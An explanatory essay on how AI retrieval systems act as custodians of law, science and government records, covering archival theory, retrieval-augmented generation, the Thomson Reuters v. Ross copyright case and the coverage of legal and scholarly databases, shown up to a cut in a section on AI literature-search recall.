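# AI Retrieval Systems as Custodians of Law, Science and Government Records

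## What makes a record authoritative, and who is its custodian?

Most readers have long obtained statutes, court decisions, scientific papers and government files through archives, libraries, journals and the law reporters who choose which judgments to print. People now increasingly ask an AI system instead, which searches a collection of documents and writes an answer. Such a system is an AI intermediary, because it stands between a person and a body of records. Its operator decides which documents it can search, which rank highest and what the answer includes, decisions that record keepers used to make. How much this change matters depends on what record keepers did and where their records got their authority.

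Suppose a landlord in Germany gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant cannot find another flat and emails an objection on grounds of hardship on 20 February. The landlord replies that only a hand-signed letter counts, and the tenant asks an AI system who is right. The landlord would have been right until the end of 2024, because section 574b of the German Civil Code required an objection in writing, which in German law means a signature by hand. Since 1 January 2025 the section has required only "text form", a legible statement on a durable medium that names the person making it, and an email qualifies. A system working from the old wording will cite the correct section but wrongly tell the tenant that the email is invalid.

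The tenant is fictional. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had a language model draft similar cases and legal experts screen them, which left 312 usable questions on German statutes. On the 115 questions whose answers depended on a recent amendment, ChatGPT-5.1, answering from its training alone, reached the right outcome 40% of the time and never gave fully correct reasoning. Newer models with later training data have since replaced it, but legislatures keep amending statutes after any model's training data ends.

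The case is awkward because the old wording is genuine and correctly printed. It was the law for years, and it meets archivists' tests for a good record.

### What archivists mean by a good record

Records managers in many countries work from ISO 15489, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. Its first part, *Information and documentation* (2016), defines a record as information that a person or organisation creates or receives, and then keeps as evidence and as an asset, either to meet a legal obligation or in the course of business. A record can take any form, from a parchment to a database entry. It includes both its content and its metadata, the data about who made it, when, in what transaction, and what has happened to it since.

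ISO names four qualities that a record should have before anyone treats it as authoritative evidence:

- Authenticity. Someone can prove that the record is what it purports to be, and that its purported author created or sent it at the purported time.
- Reliability. Readers can trust the contents as a full and accurate account of the facts. For this reason ISO wants people with direct knowledge, or the systems that routinely handle the transaction, to make the record at the time of the event or soon after.
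- Integrity. The record is complete and unaltered, and any authorised addition is visible and traceable.
- Usability. People can find the record, retrieve it and display it in reasonable time, along with its links to related records.

(The wording of the last two follows the Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record*, part of a toolkit for organisations that need to get records out of ageing document systems.)

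The December 2024 text of section 574b has all four qualities and is excellent evidence of what the law was. But the tenant needs to know whether it is still the law, and none of the four qualities settles that. For a citizen, an authoritative record is usually a document that an institution's own rules treat as the valid statement of a law, decision, finding or official act. Archival science mostly deals with whether a document is genuine, which is separate from its legal or scientific status. An answer can be wrong about either.

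### Custody, and archives that do without it

Archivists protect a record's genuineness mainly through provenance, the record's documented origin and the history of who has held and changed it. So they keep each office's papers separate and in the order the office kept them in, since a letter's place in a file often shows what it was a reply to.

The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson, who rose to head the Public Record Office in London and published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, made the classic argument for unbroken custody. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary of archival terms outlines it under *chain of custody*. Archives contain information that is unavailable elsewhere, so a reader usually has no second copy to check against. Any of it might one day come before a court, where its value depends on nobody having had the chance to tamper with it. The people responsible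 for creating the records, and then their legitimate successors, must therefore keep them free of outside influence without a gap. The chain of custody is the succession of those holders from the moment of creation.

Jenkinson also thought that archivists should not choose what to keep. The office that made the records should weed them before handing them over, and the archivist should then guard whatever arrived. Theodore Schellenberg, Jenkinson's American counterpart, found this unworkable for modern agencies, which produce far more records than a medieval exchequer did, and wanted archivists to select with future users in mind. The Canadian archivist Terry Cook objected in 1997 that Jenkinson's approach, taken to its extreme, would let officials or a state ideology distort what survives, as happened in the Soviet Union. These objections weaken Jenkinson's case on selection but leave the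 argument about tampering largely intact.

Electronic records challenged the idea that archives must hold the records they are responsible for. In 1981 the American archivist F. Gerald Ham coined the term "post-custodial" for an arrangement in which the creators of records keep them and the archive provides oversight and support. The reasons were largely practical. According to the InterPARES Trust's *post-custodialism* entry, theorists assumed that archives would never have the hardware, software and expertise to run everybody's records online, whereas the creators already had working systems that could also hold the older material.

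The Society of American Archivists' *physical custody* entry describes the South Asian American Digital Archive (SAADA), which borrows material from families, organisations and other repositories, digitises and describes it, links it to related items and puts the copies online for anyone to read. The originals stay with their owners. The *postcustodial model* guide from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez's library adds that an archive of this kind can also help the owners organise and preserve their material. Physical custody, or possession of the material, can therefore be separate from legal custody, and an archive can do a good deal of archival work with neither.

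A passage in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary warns that postcustodialism "does not equal non-custody". Somebody still holds the original, and the archive knows who that is and has an agreement with them about its care. Jenkinson based trust in a record on possession, whereas the post-custodial model bases it on this relationship. An organisation that copies records off the web and answers questions about them has neither possession of the originals nor such a relationship with their holders.

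### What counts as law, whatever the collection contains

The most useful idea for understanding a record's status, as opposed to its genuineness, comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart separated primary rules, which tell people what they must or may do, from secondary rules, which are rules about rules. Secondary rules include rules of change, which govern how rules are made, amended and repealed, and the rule of recognition, which supplies the criteria for whether something is a valid rule of the system. In Germany, the criteria for a federal statute are roughly that parliament passed it by the constitutional procedure, it appeared in the Federal Law Gazette, and no later act has displaced it.

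How often a text is repeated does not affect whether it is authoritative. The old wording of section 574b may appear in thousands of tenants' leaflets, forum posts and template letters, and the new wording in a few dozen places. This makes no difference to the law, but it can greatly affect software that learned from those texts or searches them. De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, writes in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) that "the corpus is evidence; the rule of recognition is what confers validity." A representation of law that leaves out the rules about rules, de Martim argues, cannot be used to distinguish a valid norm from one that is only common in the collection.

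A legal realist, who thinks that law is fundamentally what judges do, will not accept Hart's picture, and de Martim concedes that the argument suits positivist accounts best. This matters little here, because realists don't count copies either, but look at what courts do. A harder problem is that the criteria sometimes give no clear answer. A later statute may contradict an earlier one without naming it, and then no single act marks when the earlier one lapsed. De Martim advises that retrieval systems flag the doubt in such cases and leave the interpretation to people, which seems right, though such a system would not be easy to build.

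De Martim also uses "provenance" differently from archivists, to mean the sequence of official acts that enacted, amended and interpreted a legal text. A library could have an unbroken record of who has owned its copy of the Civil Code since it was printed and still be unable to show that section 574b is in force.

Science has no rule of recognition, but looser practices serve part of the same purpose. Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal accepts it, admits a finding to the literature. A correction fixes part of a paper, while a retraction withdraws all of it, though the journal normally leaves the paper online with a notice attached. No institution has final authority over which findings are accepted, and a paper can pass review and never persuade anyone. *Situated Epistemic Infrastructures* (Kelly, 2025) classes peer review as a "ritual" infrastructure,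 whose authority comes from a repeated procedure that appeals to shared norms and owes little to technical verification. The paper offers theory and no measurements, and its claim looks too strong, since reviewers do sometimes find mistakes. But Kelly has a point about the label "peer-reviewed", which reduces a complicated judgment to a single term. A reader who sees only the label learns little about how good the judgment was.

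Government records work more like legal ones. Official publication in a gazette fixes the text of an act. For other records, a records schedule, which ISO calls a disposition authority, sets out which ones an office may destroy, must retain or must transfer. When a file is missing, the schedule may show that somebody destroyed it lawfully, and under what authority.

The official publication of an amending act, however, typically prints only the change, so somebody has to merge it with the existing text to produce a readable version. Germany has no public, legally authoritative and machine-readable database of its past consolidated statutes. For their research, Prior and colleagues therefore relied on a private custodian, the website buzer.de, which provides unofficial versions of federal statutes with their dates.

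### Canon and corpus

The canon is the body of records that a field or legal order treats as settled or binding at a given time. Institutions establish it through their own procedures. The corpus is the collection of documents that a given system can search, which consists of whatever its builders could obtain and chose to load.

Binding law can change while its text stays the same. De Martim shows this with Brazil's constitution, which has guaranteed the presumption of innocence in the same words since 1988. In 1991 the country's supreme court held that a convicted person could nonetheless go to prison after losing a first appeal, before the judgment was final. The court reversed that position in 2009, returned to it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019. A corpus that contained the complete, current constitution but not the court's judgments would show none of these changes.

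A corpus also needs to include superseded law, with its dates attached, and the system needs to use those dates. Another question from Prior and colleagues concerns a police officer who orders a blood test from a driver on 3 March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order would be lawful under the current code of criminal procedure, but it was unlawful at the time because the exception for traffic offences took effect only on 24 August 2017. Deleting superseded law from the corpus would make this question unanswerable.

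### How a retrieval system produces an answer

Most AI intermediaries that work over a defined collection use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system first searches the corpus and then has a language model write an answer from the passages found. In plain steps:

1. Software splits each document into passages, for example one paragraph or one section of a statute at a time.
2. It builds an index, the data structure that the system searches instead of reading every document afresh. Often the index stores an embedding for each passage: a long list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
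3. When a question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding too and searches for passages close to it. A common measure is cosine similarity, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), where q stands for the question's list of numbers and d for the passage's. The nearer the result is to 1, the closer the match.
4. The system ranks the passages and keeps the top few. Prior and colleagues kept six, and then fetched the full statutory provisions from which those six came.
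5. It passes the chosen text to the language model together with the question.
6. The model writes the answer.

Some products search the open web instead. The model writes its own search queries, and the index and ranking may belong to a different company from the one whose name is on the answer.

Relevant records can be lost at each of these steps, and some of the choices look trivial to the people making them. De Martim gives an example of splitting from article 150 of the Brazilian constitution. One sub-item mentions religious entities and temples, but the rule that governments may not tax them is in the article's opening clause and an intermediate item. If the software makes the sub-item a separate passage, the model receives the list of institutions without the rule that applies to them.

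The formula in step 3 also has no term for validity. Two versions of section 574b that differ by a word or two will have nearly the same embedding, and nothing in the search favors the one in force. Prior and colleagues had to add a filter that takes the date from the question and removes every version not in force on that day before the search begins. With the filter and a curated set of statutes, ChatGPT-5.1 went from 40% correct outcomes on the amendment questions to 83%. The filter is in effect a small part of the rule of recognition, and the standard pipeline has no equivalent.

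### The custodian's five jobs

The Society of American Archivists defines "custodial" as being responsible for the care and oversight of records. A somewhat wider definition fits AI better, in which a custodian is any person, institution or system that selects, keeps, describes, corrects and gives access to records, whether by legal duty or in practice. Considering these five jobs separately shows how much of the role has moved to AI systems.

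| Job | Archive, law reporter, journal or agency | Operator of an AI intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Chooses what to preserve or publish, often under written rules | Chooses the corpus; the ranking then selects again for every question |
| Keeping | Holds the original, or knows who does | Holds copies or an index, or searches somebody else's |
| Describing | Catalogues the record and documents its provenance | Splits and indexes the record; the model then restates its content |
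| Correcting | Issues the amendment, correction or retraction | Can update its own copy and its own answers, and cannot amend the original |
| Giving access | Supplies the record | Supplies an answer, sometimes with a link to the record |

The operator of a retrieval system takes over nearly all the work of selecting records, describing them and giving access to them. An archive selects records once, under a schedule that researchers can ask to see, but a retrieval system selects them again for each question, so two people who word the same question differently may get different records. A catalogue entry helps people find a record, whereas an AI answer often replaces it because the reader doesn't go on to read the record. The answer is also a weak record by ISO's tests, since nobody with direct knowledge of the facts wrote it and it may lack the metadata needed to trace it.

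The operator of an AI system takes on almost no responsibility for keeping the original records. In this respect an AI intermediary resembles a post-custodial archive such as SAADA, which describes and provides access to material it does not own. But the people who lend papers to SAADA know that it has them, and they keep the originals on agreed terms. The operator of an AI system may have no dealings with the court, journal or agency whose records it copied. Nobody has to tell the operator if the original changes or disappears, and the operator has no part in preserving it.

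ISO 15489 defines an "agent" as any person or organisation involved in creating, capturing or managing records, and a note extends the term to software that routinely performs records processes. ISO lists indexing and format conversion among these processes, so a system that routinely indexes statutes arguably qualifies as an agent. That status carries no duty to the public, though, because organisations adopt ISO 15489 to manage their own records.

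The division of labour works worst for the remaining task, correcting errors. If the tenant receives the old rule, parliament and the gazette have nothing to correct, because their text is right. Only the retrieval system's operator can change what the next tenant reads, and it usually has no custodian's duty to do so unless it is a public body answering for its own records.

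## Who decides which law an AI system can find?

Most American lawyers now use AI at work, and looking up the law is one of their main uses for it. The most informative survey is probably the one by the State Bar of Texas, because the bar is a professional body with no AI product to sell. *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of responding attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Legal research was the most common use, at 53%.

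Companies that sell software or information to lawyers ran most of the other surveys, and got higher figures. LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) covers a poll by 8am, which makes billing and practice-management software. Nearly seven in ten of the poll's about 1,300 respondents were using generative AI for work in autumn 2025. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on answers from more than 700 lawyers. Law360 Pulse's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 47% of the law-firm attorneys surveyed used AI at least three times a week, up from 27% in 2025. LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of legal work* reports that 66% of 848 British legal professionals surveyed in January 2026 used AI for legal research. People who are keen on AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about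 it, so the true shares may be lower. But all of these surveys that have an earlier figure for comparison show a steep rise.

The tool a lawyer picks also determines which documents the lawyer can search. Among the AI users in the Texas survey, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel. Westlaw is Thomson Reuters' subscription database of US law, and CoCounsel is the company's AI assistant for lawyers. ChatGPT can search the open web, but Westlaw's editorial material is behind a paywall. Two Texas lawyers with the same question may therefore be searching different collections, and different companies decide what is in them.

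### How commercial publishers came to index the law

Private companies controlled collections of court decisions long before AI. In a common-law country, court decisions bind later courts, so lawyers need to read them. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the early United States had few official reporters to publish its decisions, so commercial publishers began publishing them. One of them, West Publishing, is now part of Thomson Reuters, and its collection became Westlaw.

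A lawyer with shelves of printed reports still needs a way to find the six cases on, say, defective notice to a tenant. West's editors provided one by reading each opinion and writing headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in it. They tied each headnote to an entry in the Key Number System, a classification of legal topics. The District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), an earlier opinion in the same case, explains how this works online. Clicking on a headnote takes the user to the passage it summarises, and clicking on a key number lists cases that make the same legal point. The system works as a retrieval index, though people built it by hand, and a case that the editors filed under an unexpected number was easy to miss.

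The editors follow detailed guidelines, some of which the appeals court quoted. A headnote should be at most 800 characters where possible and include only the essential facts. Editors generally keep to the court's own language, but the headnote has to make sense to someone without the opinion at hand.

Courts rely on Westlaw too. In an order of 27 April in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit's clerk asked both sides to discuss a decision the court had issued three weeks earlier. The clerk cited it by its Westlaw document number, "2026 WL 935309".

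### What copyright leaves free

American copyright law lets anyone copy the law itself. In 1834, the Supreme Court justices agreed that no reporter of the Court's decisions could own its opinions. Henry Wheaton, a former reporter, had sued his successor, Richard Peters, for reprinting cases from Wheaton's volumes.

The leading modern case is *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 2020. Georgia's official code of statutes includes annotations, such as summaries of court decisions that interpret each section. A LexisNexis company drafted them under contract with a state commission, and the state claimed the copyright. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal materials online, scanned and posted the entire annotated code. The court held that judges and legislators cannot be authors, for copyright purposes, of anything they produce in their official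 work. Because the commission was an arm of the legislature and legally the author of the annotations, copyright does not cover them, even though they lack the force of law.

Copyright protection therefore depends on who the author is and in what capacity they are acting. Anyone can copy a summary of a decision if a legislature's commission is its author, but a publisher can own a nearly identical summary that an editor writes on its behalf. Thomson Reuters disclaims any copyright in the opinions on Westlaw but claims it in its headnotes, synopses and Key Number System.

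Technical standards are harder to classify, because private bodies write them and governments then make them compulsory. ASTM, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials, publishes standards that model building codes incorporate, and states and cities adopt those codes as law. A builder can then break the law by ignoring a document that ASTM wrote and sells. ASTM sued UpCodes, an online research platform for the building trades, for copying such standards. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed with a lower court that UpCodes was likely to succeed with a fair use defence. Fair use is the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A court in Washington, DC had also ruled against ASTM on fair use in 2023.

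This ruling was preliminary, and it leaves ASTM's copyright in place. An AI provider that loads a binding building standard into its corpus has a good defence if ASTM sues, but that is less secure than its freedom to load a statute.

### Ross Intelligence and the 2,243 headnotes

Ross Intelligence began when three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered an IBM competition with the idea of answering legal research questions in plain language. A lawyer typed in a question, and the software returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions without writing any text of its own. Copyright didn't prevent this because nobody owned the opinions.

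Ross lacked examples of good answers from which its software could learn what makes a passage responsive to a question. It hired LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, each of which the drafters rated great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters needed a lot of questions quickly and found Westlaw's headnotes an easy source. They turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

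West's editors had, in effect, matched points of law to supporting passages for generations, and Ross used some of those matches as examples of correct answers. Ross could get the opinions for free, but not the knowledge of how to rank them. With ten million opinions to search, the ranking largely determines which ones a lawyer sees.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross could not raise money while the case was pending and closed its service in January 2021, but the litigation continued. In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute for a jury. In February 2025, he reconsidered and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes it said Ross had infringed, leaving the rest for trial, according to ABA Journal.

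Bibas drew this subset from 2,830 headnotes that an expert for Ross had identified as ones where the memo's question closely resembled the headnote and differed significantly from the opinion. For each one, he compared the question, headnote and opinion, and he kept the headnote only if no reasonable juror could doubt that the drafter had copied it.

On 29 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the ruling. It had to decide whether headnotes are original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair.

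The threshold for originality is low. At the hearing in June, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, Judge Bove said that nobody was claiming a remarkable level of creativity, but that the headnotes went beyond copying. According to the written opinion, quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), editors choose which legal issue a headnote will cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to put the point briefly and accurately, and those choices amount to the minimal "creative spark" that the law requires.

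American judges weigh four factors when deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. The panel had signalled at the hearing that purpose and market effect would count most, and Ross had a weak case on both. It had advertised itself as a rival to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Ross stressed that its users never saw a headnote, because the headnotes were used only to train the software. The court accepted that this "arguably" made the use slightly different, but called it "minimally transformative at best", because the training was a step towards a product with the same function as Westlaw.

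In the Third Circuit (2026) transcript, Ross's lawyer also relied on the building-code ruling, opening the June hearing by arguing that the UpCodes decision required the court to reverse. An article on Xira describes a brief in which Thomson Reuters replied that the decision changed nothing because fair use does not protect a commercial substitute for the original. UpCodes is a business too, so that distinction is less clear than Thomson Reuters suggests. A better distinction is that builders have to obey an incorporated standard and so need its exact words, whereas nobody has to obey a headnote. Ross also already had the opinions that the headnotes summarise.

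### Objections to the ruling, and how far it goes

Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got "merger" wrong and did fair use a disservice. Merger is the doctrine that when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, nobody may own the words, because that would amount to owning the idea. West's own guidelines lend the objection some support, because an editor who must state one point of law accurately, in 800 characters and mostly in the court's language, has few ways to write it.

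This seems a good argument against strong protection for headnotes in general. It is weaker against these 2,243, because Bibas picked them partly for wording that differed noticeably from the opinions, so there was at least one other way to make each point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had offered the court a middle position. Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* reports that the group's brief, joined by library associations and the Internet Archive, called any copyright in the headnotes "extraordinarily thin". On that view, a publisher could stop others from republishing its headnotes wholesale but could do little about software that learns from them.

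Rights holders read the ruling broadly. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that companies defending generative AI should be worried. But the court was careful to say that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, which also reports that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost at once. Even Thomson Reuters had conceded that copying to train AI might be fair in other circumstances, in a brief quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*.

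Under the ruling, a legal retrieval company may still load every published opinion and train its ranking on questions that its own lawyers write from those opinions, but it may not use a competitor's editorial work as a shortcut. This adds an expense for a well-funded company, and it could stop three students with a good idea from competing at all.

The Third Circuit's clerk gave Ross until 3 November to ask for a rehearing (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026). Ross then asked the full court to review the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026), and Ross's lawyers plan to petition the Supreme Court, which accepts only a small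 fraction of such requests.

### When the updates stop

Ross is also trying to reopen, and this has led to a second lawsuit, over the free part of its material. The ten million opinions may belong to nobody, but Ross paid a supplier that gathered them from hundreds of courts, put them into a consistent format and kept adding new ones. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) sets out the terms, mostly from the complaint. In September 2017 Ross licensed the case law database of Casemaker, a legal research company, for $900,000, and agreed to pay another $50,000 a year, in quarterly instalments, for new decisions. The database licence was perpetual, while the update service ran for three-year terms that renewed automatically unless Ross gave notice.

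Casemaker merged with a rival, Fastcase, at the end of 2020. Fastcase merged with another research company, vLex, in 2023, and Clio, which sells software to law firms, bought the combined company in 2025. A start-up looking for a bulk supply of American case law in 2017 could have approached Casemaker, Fastcase or vLex, which now all have the same owner.

In June 2026, Ross co-founder Andrew Arruda emailed Clio's chief executive to say that Ross was restarting and to ask what it owed. Clio declined to turn the feed back on. After four months of letters, Clio asked a federal court in Virginia on 22 October to declare that it has no duty to supply any updates.

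Much depends on two short emails from February 2021, just after Ross went offline. A Fastcase executive wrote that the company expected to pause its invoices but wanted to check first, and Arruda answered that things were "on pause for now". Ross argues that the emails suspended the whole agreement by mutual consent, and that the update service renewed automatically in 2020, 2023 and 2026 and therefore runs until 2029. It also argues that Fastcase could not stop sending bills and then treat nonpayment as a breach, and that Clio never gave it the required notice and thirty days to fix the alleged breach.

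Clio replies that the emails were only about invoices and that the contract allows changes only in a signed document. It also says that Ross had stopped its quarterly payments by mid-2020 and then kept silent for more than five years. Ross points to nine bank transfers in 2019 and 2020 as proof of payment, but Clio says those were for a separate licence covering statutes and regulations. The emails do mention only invoices, which helps Clio. But it would be odd to ask a customer about pausing invoices on a contract that both sides considered over.

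Whoever wins, the dispute shows how quickly a legal corpus goes out of date. Clio does not contest Ross's rights in the cases it received before the shutdown, so Ross may have a lawful copy of centuries of American case law that stops in January 2021. Every opinion in it would be genuine, but a lawyer searching it could not tell which ones courts have since overruled, and would not find the 2026 decision in Ross's own case. Each year's updates cost about an eighteenth of the database's price, and without them the database becomes steadily more dangerous to rely on.

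### The publishers' case

Thomson Reuters and its competitors have a reasonable argument that somebody must pay for the editorial work. Editors read new opinions, write the headnotes and classify them. Others maintain the citator, the service that shows whether later decisions have overruled a case. Subscriptions fund this work, and if a rival can take the results and undercut the price, there will be less money for editors. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* summarises the case Thomson Reuters made to the court. The company argued that Ross's copying harmed both the market for Westlaw subscriptions and a growing market in licences for AI training data. It also pointed out that Ross could have built its product from the opinions it already had.

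Under the contract, Casemaker charged one customer $50,000 a year for a feed of new, unedited decisions, less than the salary of one experienced legal editor. The price is a rough guide to what unedited decisions are worth, though it understates the cost of running the service because Casemaker could sell the same feed to others. It suggests that the editing, which copyright protects, is the expensive part of a legal database.

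The weak point is that Ross, on Thomson Reuters' own account, asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused. A fee would have covered the cost of the editing, but a refusal lets the owner of the best index decide who may build a competing one. Thomson Reuters meanwhile used its headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, its own AI search function. Businesses are generally free to turn competitors away, and it would be strange to single out this one for doing so. But this is an index to public law, and lawyers and judges organised their work around it for a century.

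### Free collections

The main open alternative in the United States is CourtListener, a website run by the Free Law Project, a California non-profit. It collects new opinions from court websites and has added millions of older ones that Harvard's law library scanned from printed reports. It holds more than nine million decisions, about as many as Ross had, and developers can download them in bulk. A start-up today could get most of what Ross bought from Casemaker without asking a competitor's permission.

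The Free Law Project also runs RECAP, an archive of filings and orders in federal cases. The federal courts sell these documents through PACER, their online system, usually for ten cents a page. When people who have installed the RECAP browser extension buy a document, the extension automatically adds a copy to the archive, where others can read it free. The archive has grown to tens of millions of documents this way. It includes the clerk's order on Ross's rehearing deadline, and PayAuthors links to that copy.

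Because RECAP depends heavily on what its users buy, its coverage is best for cases that interest lawyers, journalists and researchers. For an obscure dispute it may have the docket, which is the court's list of everything filed in a case, but few of the documents. An AI system that searches the archive will therefore find much more on a famous copyright case than on an ordinary employment claim.

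A bigger gap is in the state courts, which hear the great majority of American cases, including nearly all evictions, divorces and debt claims. CourtListener has many decisions of state appeals courts. But PACER covers only federal courts, and state trial courts keep their dockets in separate systems, often one per county, with their own fees and limits on bulk copying. No archive on RECAP's scale exists for them. An American tenant using a system built on open data can therefore find out what the state's highest court has said about eviction notices, but usually not how judges in the local housing court apply those rulings. Commercial databases cover state trial courts better, but still unevenly.

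In England and Wales, by contrast, a public archive controls the collection. Since April 2022 the National Archives has published judgments on its Find Case Law website. Its standard licence lets anyone copy and republish them for free but excludes computational analysis, meaning the use of software to process judgments in bulk. A company that wants to build an AI search index must apply for a separate licence, also free, and explain what it intends to do. The archive could keep a system out by refusing, much as Thomson Reuters did with Ross, but it is a public body working to published conditions, which an applicant can cite to contest a refusal. The collection consists mainly of judgments from the higher courts and tribunals. Most county court possession cases, which English landlords bring to evict tenants, never produce a published judgment.

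## Who decides which scientific papers an AI system can find?

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States for *AI in Science* and found that nearly half use AI every day. Only 7% use it rarely or never, according to Hall's breakdown in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The survey may somewhat overstate AI use. Hall points out that the respondents came from online panels, where heavy users may be over-represented, and most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI.

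Fewer surveys separate reading and searching from other uses of AI. In a white paper from the publisher Springer Nature, nearly half of more than 10,400 respondents said they often used AI for "information gathering and editing", which combines two different tasks (*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, 2026). In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) sorted over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The clearest figure for search comes from a 2025 survey of 3,825 researchers, about 23% of whom used AI to look for papers, mostly alongside ordinary search (KhPI Library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature*). That share has probably risen since, because general use of AI was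 growing quickly. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which general use rose from 37% to 58% between 2024 and 2025.

The choice of tool matters here, as it does for lawyers, because chatbots usually search the open web while specialist tools search databases of scholarly papers. General-purpose models made up 76% of the AI tools that respondents named for the white paper, according to the Japanese version of Springer Nature's announcement (Nature Japan's *若手研究者が牽引する、研究活動におけるAIを起点とした情報の発見・探索への転換*, 2026).

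### A paper's route into an answer

Unlike court opinions, scientific papers usually have an owner. Authors who publish in a subscription journal normally give the publisher the copyright or an exclusive licence, so the publisher decides whether an AI company may copy the full text. Some publishers sell that permission. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would pay it an initial $10 million for access to its content, and some authors complained that nobody had told them. Authors have more say if they choose open access, which makes the paper free to read and often free to copy. They can also post a preprint, a version released before peer review, on a server such as arXiv.

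The paper next has to get into a scholarly index, a database of titles, authors, abstracts and citations. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, owns Scopus, and the information company Clarivate owns Web of Science. Both indexes mostly admit whole journals rather than individual papers. An outside board advises Elsevier on which journals to take, while Clarivate relies on its own editors. Both require titles and abstracts in English, so a journal published entirely in Portuguese won't qualify, however good it is.

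OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are more open. OpenAlex is a non-profit project, and Semantic Scholar belongs to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Both gather records automatically from publishers, registries and repositories, which makes their coverage wider and their data messier. Developers can use them for free, so many independent AI search tools run on them. Elsevier publishes journals, decides which of its rivals' journals enter Scopus, and sells Scopus AI, an assistant that answers questions from that index. Thomson Reuters has a rather similar position in American law.

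A tool may index a paper without being able to search its full text. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) describes how Asta, Ai2's research assistant, turns a user's question into two searches of Semantic Scholar. One matches keywords against about 108 million abstracts. The other looks for relevant passages in the full text of just over 12 million open-access papers, or roughly one for every nine abstracts. If a paywalled paper on a drug trial mentions a side effect only in a table, Asta cannot find it there.

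Most of what Asta retrieves also comes from full texts. In the first round of ten test questions, it retrieved an average of 249 passages and only 11 abstracts per question. Ranking software designed by Ai2 then keeps the 50 most relevant passages, and a language model writes the report from quotes in them. Asta can still cite the abstract of a paywalled paper if one of those quotes mentions the paper.

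An AI system can omit papers even at the writing stage. For *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude 31 papers on sustainable food systems and asked for a review of about 1,500 words. Claude left out 11. The word limit may explain some of this, but a reader of the review would not know that those papers existed.

A general-purpose chatbot relies on a search engine instead of a scholarly index, so the papers it finds depend on the engine's ranking and on how many results the model reads. Lahlou and colleagues list other hazards, such as old articles that exist online only as scans without machine-readable text. They expect books, book chapters and older work to be the most disadvantaged, which is unfortunate because a field's founding works are often old, in books and behind paywalls. Language is another obstacle because most AI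 systems work best in English, as Chesterman and Loy (2026) note in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

### How many of the experts' papers the tools find

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on research about AI itself, and the tools did badly even though most of that research is free on arXiv. This suggests that paywalls are not the main problem.

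They began with more than 200 survey articles about large language models and kept 72 that other researchers had cited heavily and that sorted the literature into a diagram of categories. The 72 surveys provided 3,815 papers, about 53 each. Zhang and colleagues then gave the topic of each survey to seven "deep research" agents, systems that search repeatedly, read what turns up and write a long report. They measured recall, the share of all relevant records that a search returns, by treating the experts' papers as the relevant ones:

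recall = (experts' papers that the agent found) / (all the experts' papers)

Precision has the same top line, divided by the number of papers the agent listed.

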